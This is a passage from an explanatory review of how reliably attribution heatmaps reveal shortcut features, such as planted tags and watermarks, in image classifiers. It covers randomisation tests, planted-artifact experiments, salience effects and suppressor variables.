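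The score was the share of positive attribution that fell in the correct cell, which is artifact relevance without the negative values and with a grid cell as the mask. The gradient methods scored almost perfectly because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected image changes nothing. Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted the disconnected image because it averages each feature map's gradient over the whole grid, then highlights every place where that map is active.

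| Method | Random weights, 2018 | Disconnected images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | passed | almost perfect |
| Guided backpropagation | failed | almost perfect |
| Integrated gradients | signs changed, absolute pattern largely stayed | almost perfect |
| Grad-CAM | passed | highlighted the disconnected image |

The two tests rank guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM in opposite order, so neither test can replace the other. DiFull detects attribution to pixels that have no path to the output. In an ordinary classifier, a ruler nearly always has such a path, and the question is whether the model uses it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot be used to evaluate attributions inside the connected cell.

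### Results for vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and pass information between them using a mechanism called attention. Recent transformer papers often run the weight test on the method they propose, and the method usually passes. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised a small transformer from the top layer down and reports, based on example images, that its attention maps lost their structure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found low similarity between maps from before and after randomisation, though the similarity was higher when measured by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

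Whether a heatmap passes a test with randomized weights can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer that produces its own heatmap along with its prediction. With fully random weights, this heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, which suggests that it barely depends on the model. But the top 10% of patches in the two heatmaps had an overlap of 0.109, close to the 0.10 or so expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative. Smooth heatmaps with only positive values almost always have a high cosine similarity, because every patch adds to the score. Integrated gradients had the lowest cosine similarity after randomization, at 0.628.

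*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the paths that relevance takes back through a network to the pixels. These paths can differ clearly between a trained and a randomised network even when the two heatmaps look alike. Artifact relevance uses only the heatmap, so it would not detect that difference.

### Running the check on the score itself

None of these similarity measures says directly whether the share on an artifact depends on training. It is easy to find out: compute artifact relevance for the trained network, then for copies with random weights, using the same images, masks and output. Here is an invented example with a melanoma classifier and rulers that cover 4% of each photograph:

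| Network | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on skin photographs | 12% | 12% |
| Pretrained on everyday photographs only | 11% | 9% |
| Random weights, average of 20 copies | 11% | 4% |
| Random weights, lowest to highest | 9–13% | 3–5% |

Both methods give the trained network an area-normalised score of 3. With method A, random networks score almost the same, so we can learn little about training from the 12%. With method B, the trained network scores higher than all 20 random copies, which would happen only one time in 21 if training had no effect on the score. But the pretrained network already reaches 9%, so most of the rise came before training on skin photographs began.

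For the comparison to be valid, every heatmap must be computed for the melanoma logit, because a random network's predicted class is arbitrary. Masks derived from the trained network's activations should stay fixed. All the layers need new weights, because Binder and colleagues showed that much of a heatmap can persist when only the top layers change. How the random weights are drawn also matters, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), and the original network's initialisation scheme is a natural choice.

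A network trained on shuffled labels is a less clean baseline because it has to memorise individual photographs, and a ruler in an unusual position may help it do so. A high share of the heatmap on the ruler could then reflect real reliance on it.

If the trained and random networks give the ruler the same average share of the heatmap, that average shouldn't count as evidence of a shortcut. The attribution method isn't necessarily broken, though. The trained network's heatmaps may concentrate on the ruler in some photographs and avoid it in others, while the random networks' heatmaps put 11% on it every time. Comparing the scores image by image would reveal this difference.

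*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for attribution methods, calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. Pure noise would pass them, because it changes completely each time it is computed. Even a stable score that rises with training can mislead. For example, a network might learn early filters that help it recognise hairs by responding strongly to thin parallel lines. A ruler's tick marks would then receive more attribution than in a random network, even if the later layers had learned to cancel their effect on the diagnosis.

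## Do heatmaps reveal a shortcut that was planted on purpose?

A heatmap can pass the randomisation tests and still not show what a model relies on. To check whether it does, researchers need a model whose shortcut they already know. They usually plant the shortcut by adding an artifact to the training images of one class, then train the model and see whether its heatmaps highlight the artifact.

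Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis without being told that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They ask whether the usual explanation methods would alert her.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

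The experiment used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays on a five-step scale, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. The three artifacts were a small "MGH" hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each artifact appeared in images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared with children who had not reached puberty.

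Planting an artifact doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, so Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance separately with what they call the spurious score. They took images that lacked the artifact and that the model had not assigned to the artifact's class. Then they added the artifact and counted how many moved into that class:

spurious score = (images that move into the artifact's class) / (all images tested in this way)

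If 180 out of 200 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag appears, the score is 0.90. A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artifacts, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class.

This is an insertion test, which adds the artifact to inputs that lack it and records how the predictions change. It doesn't use heatmaps, so we have good reason to trust the labels "spurious" and "normal". The score only counts changes of class, though, so a tag might still make a normal model slightly more confident. Models that score between 0.1 and 0.85 belong to neither group, so the experiment compares heavy reliance with almost none.

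The researchers produced heatmaps with four methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared the heatmaps in four ways using SSIM, the structural similarity index from the randomisation tests. The "ideal heatmap" below marks only the artifact.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | Spurious model's heatmap, artifact present, with the ideal heatmap | The heatmap shows the shortcut |
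| CCM (cause for concern) | Spurious and normal models' heatmaps, artifact absent | Nothing looks unusual to someone who only sees clean images |
| FAM (false alarm) | Spurious and normal models' heatmaps, artifact present | The two models are hard to tell apart |
| FAM-GT (false alarm against ground truth) | Normal model's heatmap, artifact present, with the ideal heatmap | The heatmap suggests a shortcut that the model doesn't have |

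### Results for the tag and the blur

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Artifact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

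As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that standard, the heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. Guided backpropagation did best, even though it had failed the randomisation tests.

But the normal models' heatmaps also resembled the ideal heatmap, with values between 0.46 and 0.61. For the dog breeds, the plain gradient's heatmaps looked more like "only the tag" for models that ignored the tag (0.76) than for models that relied on it (0.71), which is the wrong order. Visual salience, covered in the next section, is one possible cause.

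The heatmaps clearly failed the blur test. The spurious models relied heavily on the blur, but K-SSD was at most 0.21 for the hand X-rays and never exceeded 0.35 on any task. The low scores may be partly due to the ideal heatmap, which covers the whole background. A network could recognise blur from a few edges that should have been sharp, and a heatmap of those edges would look very different from an evenly lit background, even if all its attribution were in the right region. The black circle that Pahde and colleagues added to skin photographs caused a similar mismatch, because the networks responded to its rim.

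The CCM results are harder to interpret. Except for guided backpropagation, the values are between 0.35 and 0.39, so the heatmaps of spurious and normal models were only weakly similar on clean images. The engineer can't use this difference to detect the shortcut, because she has no normal model to compare hers with. Even if she had one, two normal models with different starting weights might differ just as much, and a difference on clean images wouldn't tell her that the problem is a tag.

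None of these numbers measures artifact relevance. SSIM compares two images in small windows and averages the results, so it depends heavily on the large area where there is no tag. Suppose the windows that touch the tag make up a tenth of the image. A blank heatmap would match the ideal one in the other nine tenths and get an SSIM of at least 0.9, even with no attribution on the tag. So we can't tell from a K-SSD of 0.65 whether the tag received 20% of the attribution or 80%.

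### How 200 people used the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend dog-breed models for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some learned in advance that the model they were rating might rely on spurious signals.

One group saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Another saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user has chosen and illustrated with example images, such as a tag. A third saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

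| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. The heatmaps may have been of some use, since even among people with no warning, the spurious model's median rating was 3 with heatmaps and 4 without any explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images gave a 3 to every model, good or bad, so people may have chosen 3 simply because they were unsure.

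The paper concludes that these methods can confirm that a model relies on an artifact if the artifact is visible and the user already knows about it. A user who doesn't know about the artifact will usually miss it. To confirm a suspicion, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the heatmap on images that contain the artifact, for the class that it accompanied in training.

This affects artifact relevance less than it affects heatmaps in general. Computing the score requires a mask, and people only draw masks around artifacts they already suspect. So the score is mostly used in the favourable case, where the artifact is known and often visible. The results for the blur and for the normal models are more worrying, because both problems remain even when the user knows exactly what to look for.

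### Can a computer find what people miss?

The main reply came the same year from Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. On a simple task with planted stripes, for example, an ideal heatmap had a K-SSD of 1.000, while a heatmap of pure noise had 0.965.

This seems to conflict with the original paper, which reports that the SSIM of two random images is close to zero. The heatmaps' scaling may explain the conflict. SSIM includes small constants that prevent division by zero, and their size depends on the range of values the user assumes. If the heatmap's values are tiny compared with that range, the constants dominate and push the result towards 1. The difference between a K-SSD of 0.65 in one paper and 0.85 in another may therefore be due to the scaling as much as to the heatmaps.

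Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measure with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks on images with the artifact planted in one class and 100 on clean images. They used heatmaps from 70 networks in each group to train the classifier to predict which kind of network produced a heatmap, then tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy on the test heatmaps is the divergence score, where 0.5 means that the heatmaps contain no usable information about the shortcut.

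The images were simple computer-made shapes from two public collections, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the heatmaps came from integrated gradients:

| Planted artifact | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The classifier even worked on artifact-free images from unrelated classes, with an accuracy of at least 0.98 on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of a shortcut in these heatmaps.

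This is good evidence that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut even when they look normal, but it does not help the engineer much. The classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which had been trained on the artifact it was supposed to detect. To build such a classifier, she would need to know about the hospital tag, or at least guess it. This evidence doesn't show whether a classifier trained on squares would detect a stripe, which is what matters for unknown artifacts.

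It is also somewhat unclear what the classifier detects. Cardozo and colleagues built artificial heatmaps that put all relevance on the stripe when the model would use it and all relevance on the shape otherwise. The classifier's accuracy on these was only 0.82, because heatmaps for unrelated classes without the stripe were the same for both kinds of model. Its accuracy on real heatmaps for 3dshapes was higher, so it must have used other differences, perhaps side effects of training on altered images. Artifact relevance discards nearly all of this information because it measures only the share of the heatmap in one region.

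### Leaving the model no alternative

In most experiments that plant a shortcut, the model can also solve the task without it. A network trained on watermarked dogs can still learn what dogs look like. If 40% of its heatmap then falls on the watermark, it is hard to know whether that share matches how much the network relies on the watermark.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues avoided this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) by making the rest of the image useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and relabeled each one at random, with equal odds of either class. Then they altered every photograph in the positive class, for example by adding a watermark. With random labels, a network that does not use the alteration should be right about half the time.

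More generally, if each photograph keeps its original label with probability r and gets the other label otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. A network could beat this by luck on a small test set, but that quickly becomes less likely as the set grows. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the probability of guessing at least 95% of the labels correctly is less than 1 in 10^43.

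The researchers then measured artifact relevance, the share of absolute attribution that fell on the altered region. Their mask covers every place where the alteration could have been. For the watermark, which appeared at a random position inside a rectangle, the mask is the whole rectangle. This makes the test lenient, because attribution to the blank space around the text also counts as correct.

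They trained 100 networks, using five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of noisy pixels. About 70% of the networks had a test accuracy above 95%. For these, the share should be close to 100%, whatever the region's size.

None of the five attribution methods consistently came close to putting all its attribution in the altered regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. Its area-normalised score was therefore roughly 1.7, about halfway between 1 (no emphasis) and the maximum of 2.5. The other methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each method's performance also depended on the kind of alteration.

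Expecting 100% may be too strict. The coin flips guarantee that a network's correct answers come from the alteration, but a heatmap explains the logit rather than the answer. A network can use the watermark to get every answer right while its logit still varies slightly with the bird's plumage, by too little to change any answer. Some of the attribution outside the mask could then be accurate. Zhou and colleagues consider such distraction small because these networks make so few mistakes, but accuracy doesn't show how much a logit varies.

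Even so, the result makes low scores hard to interpret, because a network can rely on an artifact for essentially all of its accuracy and still have an artifact relevance well below 100%. An auditor who measures 50% artifact relevance on a real model can't conclude that the other half of the decision comes from legitimate features. Before using an attribution method on the real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a model that must use a known artifact and checking what score the method gives it.

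### Shortcuts that work through absence

The networks in this experiment could use the watermark both to predict "positive" when it was present and to predict "negative" when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues found that heatmaps often revealed reliance on its presence better than on its absence. They suggest that the network detects watermarks and predicts "negative" by default when there is none. A method like LIME can hide a watermark and measure how the prediction changes, but it can't easily add one that is missing.

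In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one such mistake, a Grad-CAM heatmap mainly highlighted the sheep and did not indicate that the missing square had caused the error.

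The user would have had a better chance of finding the shortcut by looking at an image with the square, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. But people investigating a failing model naturally start with its mistakes, which here were the images without the square.

Bacha and George get around this by making heatmaps of training images instead. They first compare gradients to find training images that affected the prediction. A training image was helpful if adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error on it also reduces the error on the test image, and harmful if the adjustment increases the error on the test image. They then calculate how a slight change to each pixel of the training image would affect the similarity between the two images' gradients. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with the red square, and the heatmap was concentrated on the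 square.

### Does the score rise in step with reliance?

A score can be useful for comparisons even if it is consistently too low, as long as it rises and falls with reliance. This matters most for corrected models. Someone who reports that artifact relevance fell from 40% to 10% wants readers to conclude that reliance fell by a similar amount. To test whether the score tracks reliance, researchers need models that rely on an artifact to different degrees.

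Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing artifact relevance itself. Because the labels are random, a network can only exceed 50% accuracy by using the alteration, so its accuracy shows how far it has learned to do so. They computed the attribution share at several points during training, as accuracy climbed. The share rose fairly consistently for SHAP with watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and alteration.

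They also varied the alteration's visibility while keeping its region the same, for instance by changing the watermark's text size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave more attribution to more visible watermarks. This complicates SHAP's good result, because a faint watermark could score lower than a bold one even when the model depends on both. The other combinations showed no consistent trend.

In a third experiment, they varied r from 0.5 to 1.0, so that the birds themselves became more and more informative. They compared the results with what the Shapley value would assign if the payoff were accuracy. Suppose the network is always right. Adding the watermark first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Adding it after the bird raises accuracy from at most r to 1, a gain of at least 1 − r. The Shapley value averages these two gains, and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives:

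watermark's share ≥ 1.5 − r

This is 100% when r is 0.5, and at least 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP's share for watermarks fell clearly as r rose. The plain gradient followed the predicted range only on images that contained the watermark. The other alterations did not show this pattern, even with SHAP.

The benchmark is questionable at high values of r. When r is 1, the bird alone is enough to get every answer right, and a network might ignore the watermark completely. An accurate heatmap would then give the watermark a share near zero, while the formula still requires at least 50%. An insertion test on each network would have been a better standard.

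Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras. They put a text watermark in a random corner of some zebra images and varied how often it appeared in training. A segmentation program divided each test image into named parts, such as eyes, mane, hooves and watermark. The researchers averaged an LRP heatmap over each part and ranked the parts, with rank 1 for the highest average. They also compared each network's accuracy on test images with and without watermarks.

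The watermark stood out in the rankings once it was on about 15% of the zebra images. Accuracy changed little until the figure passed 25%. From there on, the two measures behaved very differently:

| Measure | At about 25% of zebras watermarked | At the highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the watermark | about 2.3 | about 1.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the watermark is present | 3.6 points | 50 points |

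A change of 50 points means that the network had learned only the watermark and classified every image without it as a horse. Yet its average rank was less than one place better than that of a network whose accuracy barely depended on the watermark.

Some of this levelling off is unavoidable, because no part can rank higher than first, whether it gets twice as much attribution as the eyes or fifty times as much. Artifact relevance has more room to grow, so this experiment doesn't show that it would level off at the same point. But someone who saw only the ranks would badly underestimate how different the two networks were.

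Hinns and Martens emphasise the other end of the curve, where the heatmaps seem to reveal the shortcut before it shows up in accuracy. This is plausible, because a watermark can raise the zebra logit in every image but change few answers if the stripes are already enough to decide. The network may also have detected the watermark without using it much. Recording the change in the logit when the watermark is added would separate these explanations, because it would reveal an influence too small to change the predicted class.

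Bacha and George found a clearer upward trend with their heatmaps of training images. They used small photographs of dogs, ships and cars, and added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training dogs, in 17 steps. As the patch became more common, the networks mistook more patched ships for dogs. At each step, they took five patched ships, found the ten most harmful training images for each, and measured what fraction of the top 10% of pixels in those images' heatmaps lay on the patch. This fraction rose along with the errors.

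But part of the rise may come from the choice of images. When more of the training dogs have a patch, more of the harmful training images are likely to have one too, and an image without a patch can't contribute much to the fraction. The measure could therefore rise even if the heatmap of each patched image stayed the same.

In the most recent of these experiments, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026, *Hide and Seek*) planted a block of solid colour on anywhere from 0% to 100% of the training images, with a different colour for each class. They measured the attribution to real features of the images, such as hair or glasses in photographs of faces, rather than to the block. This attribution should fall as a network relies more on the block.

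They compared this with the gap between the network's accuracy on clean images and on images with the block. If a method tracks the change, its results should correlate strongly and positively with the gap across the 11 networks. They tested TCAV, three versions of PCBM, and their own method. PCBM fits a simpler model based on named concepts and reads off its weights. Their own method hides the part of the image that shows a concept and records how far the predicted probability falls.

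| Method | Face photographs | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |

Neither of the TCAV correlations is statistically significant, and two versions of PCBM were right on one collection and wrong on the other. Success on a single dataset is therefore not enough reason to trust a method. The experiment did not include pixel heatmaps such as gradients or LRP, so it did not directly test artifact relevance. A correlation of 0.85 also doesn't mean that the score is proportional to reliance. But only the method that altered the image and reran the model followed the change on both collections.

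## Does a high score mean that the model relies on the artifact?

Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight a hospital tag even when the network barely responds to it. But they measured false alarms by comparing whole heatmaps, so their results do not show whether the share of a heatmap on the artifact is misleading in the same way. Clark and colleagues tested this with the area-normalised score by putting one watermark on a fixed set of test photographs and varying only what the networks had learned about it.

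### Three versions of the same cats and dogs

The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with some text, placed near the top of the picture. Clark and colleagues made three versions of the training data. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did. In the third version, no picture had it. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on data of all three versions. The table shows the average AUC for telling dogs from cats.

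| Watermarks in training | Tested on class-linked watermarks | Tested on balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-linked networks did best when the watermark was still associated with dogs, and their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer was, so they had clearly learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well in every condition. If the score measures use of the shortcut, it should be much higher for the class-linked networks than for the balanced ones.

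Clark and colleagues computed heatmaps with five methods. Two of them, integrated gradients and LRP-ε (close to the basic LRP rule), appeared in earlier sections. Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values by averaging gradients between a baseline and the image. LRP-αβ gives positive contributions extra weight. Deconvolution passes a signal back through the network and sets its negative values to zero at each ReLU. These are the average scores for the dog photographs, and those for cats are similar:

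| Method | Class-linked | Balanced | None in training | Watermark removed from the test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.01–1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.04–1.20 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.04–1.19 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.06–1.21 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 0.97–1.15 |

The score is roughly 2 when the watermark is visible and roughly 1 when it isn't, whatever the network learned. With integrated gradients, the watermark gets about 22% of the attribution in the class-linked networks and 20% in the balanced ones. The highest scores come from networks that never saw a watermark in training and so could not have learned the shortcut. Moving the watermark to a random position in each picture gave similar results.

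Clark and colleagues also found that, across all three groups of networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explains between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in scores. The difference between class-linked and balanced training explains only 2% to 3%.

The second figure understates the effect of training because half of the images in that calculation have no watermark, and their scores are close to 1 for every network. For watermarked dogs alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the difference between class-linked and balanced training explains roughly 11% to 28% of the variation in scores, depending on the method. The two kinds of training do change scores in the expected direction for all five methods, but to use this difference, an auditor would need a version of her network with balanced training for comparison. From a score of 1.8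 alone, she can't tell whether the network learned the shortcut.

### Edges and brightness

Clark and colleagues attribute most of the effect to visual salience. For comparison, they made "heatmaps" with a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero in a uniform area and large at a sharp edge. The filter doesn't involve a network, yet it gave the watermark an average score of 1.58 on the dog photographs, close to the 1.64 that integrated gradients gave for the balanced networks. The raw pixel values, used as a heatmap, scored 1.39.

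*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that edge detectors sometimes did better than attribution methods at locating the shapes that determined the label in an artificial benchmark.

To separate the effect of edges from that of brightness, Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with the number scale reversed, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. New networks trained on the reversed numbers were about as accurate as the original ones. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the score. With integrated gradients, it also lowered the score for the class-linked and balanced networks, but made no clear difference for the networks trained without watermarks. Adding the watermark still raised the score with deconvolution and LRP-αβ.

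The reversal makes sense for methods that multiply a gradient by a pixel's value. Suppose the watermarked pixels average 0.7, the others average 0.5, and the gradients are about equally large everywhere. The watermark covers 12.1% of the picture, so its score is 0.7 / (0.121 × 0.7 + 0.879 × 0.5), or about 1.3. On the reversed scale, the averages are 0.3 and 0.5, and the score drops to about 0.6.

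The baseline was zero for both heatmaps, which means a black image on the usual scale and a white one on the reversed scale. A pale watermark differs a lot from black and very little from white. A defender of integrated gradients could fairly say that the two heatmaps therefore measure different things, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the network uses the watermark, because the answer shouldn't depend on how a file stores brightness.

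The lightness experiment gave similar results for a shortcut that covers the whole image. Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. For the class-linked version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. For the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. This shortcut was much stronger than the watermark, and the class-linked networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data.

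For four of the five methods, the lightness channel got more attribution in lightened photographs and less in darkened ones, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. Part of this is again arithmetic, because lightening a photograph increases the values in that channel. Deconvolution, the fifth method, behaved as one would hope. Its attribution to lightness rose slightly for both darkened and lightened photographs in the class-linked networks and didn't noticeably change in the others.

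So salience isn't the only influence on a heatmap, and it isn't always the strongest. The copyright tag in the horse photographs was equally visible to both programs, but only one program's heatmap concentrated on it. The evidence that this program relied on the tag still holds, because it includes edits to the photographs as well as the heatmap. Clark and colleagues' work undermines the inference that a model has learned a shortcut when the only evidence is a tag that is bright in the heatmap and nobody has tried such edits.

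### Features that cancel noise

An artifact might also get a high score without being a shortcut if the network uses it to correct for distortion. The balanced watermark carries no information about the animal, but where the logo covers part of a dog, it distorts the dog's appearance. A good network could estimate the distortion from the parts of the logo that lie on plain background, and subtract it.

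Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It has no association with the label, but it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with an example that goes back to a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. Let the label z be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let η be random noise that has nothing to do with the animal. The model gets two features:

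x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The first feature, x₁, is the label z plus noise, and the second, x₂, is just the same noise. Predicting the label from x₂ alone is no better than guessing, but the model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the weight of x₁.

The second feature, x₂, can even get a larger weight than x₁ in magnitude. If x₂ records the noise at 40% strength (x₂ = 0.4η), the model has to multiply it by −2.5 to cancel the noise. Someone who reads weights as importance would conclude that x₂ matters 2.5 times as much as x₁.

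Wilming and colleagues then consider a more realistic case in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. The best possible linear classifier has the weights

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. The suppressor therefore gets a weight whenever the noise is correlated at all. For this classifier, they derive what each attribution method would report. The gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all credit the suppressor. So do tests that delete or shuffle one feature and measure the loss in accuracy, because losing x₂ really does make the predictions worse.

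The methods that assign zero to the suppressor all use statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them, from the 2014 paper, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the simple example, the output equals z, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal, which fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and converts its weights in a similar way. PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than other methods on a benchmark with suppressors.

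### Is a suppressor something the model relies on?

That depends on what "relies on" means. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues distinguish importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the label. A suppressor variable influences the decision but has no statistical relation to the label.

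Their example is a blood marker for a disease that is equally common in men and women. Healthy men have higher levels of the marker than healthy women, so a good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, which means that sex influences its output. A doctor who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease. Forcing the model to ignore sex would make its diagnoses worse.

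*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a similar problem with a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test. In its simplified formula, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing, but it is the expected reading for a healthy person who ate 100 units of carbohydrate. Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct given the glucose reading, but it is easy to misread as a benefit of eating a lot.

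Even "influence on the output" is ambiguous for an artifact, because it matters what exactly the experimenter changes. Here is the two-feature model again, for a dog:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise of 0.8 in both features | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Same, but with x₂ reset to 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Resetting only x₂, which is pure noise, changes the output a lot. Adding the noise to both features changes nothing, because the model cancels it. An insertion test is like the second case, since a pasted watermark changes every pixel it touches, including those that show the animal. If a network cancelled the watermark perfectly, an insertion test would find no reliance on it, but a heatmap would still give it substantial attribution. In the two-feature example, multiplying each weight by its feature's value gives 1.8 for x₁ and −0.8 for x₂, so 31% of the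 absolute attribution falls on x₂.

Developers of attribution methods have mostly favored influence on the output. The closest thing to a reply to Clark and colleagues is a paper from several years before their study, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). Its authors include the two inventors of SHAP, and it argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation that is true to the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the data and uses a model only to learn about them.

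They also show that using the wrong version of Shapley values can mislead. They trained a model to predict mortality without giving it body mass index. The "true to the data" version still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features that the model did use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call such attributions counterintuitive.

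A heatmap meant to measure reliance should be true to the model, so it can correctly highlight a suppressor, but that highlight doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods that can't tell suppressors from features associated with the label can't answer questions about confounding, where a common cause links a feature to the label. For example, a photographer who stamps every picture and prefers to photograph dogs would link the stamp to the label "dog". Switching to the "true to the data" version of Shapley values doesn't fix this, since Wilming and colleagues show that it also credits the suppressor.

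If the artifact is known, researchers can easily answer part of this question without a heatmap by counting how often the artifact appears in each class of the training data. If the proportions are equal, as in the balanced set, the artifact alone doesn't predict the label, and Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" the network might only make it less accurate.

But equal proportions in both classes don't fully rule out a shortcut. Martin and Haufe concede that a feature can matter without being associated with the label on its own. Suppose a watermark appears on indoor photographs of dogs and outdoor photographs of cats. It could be equally common in both classes, and a network could still combine it with the background to guess the animal.

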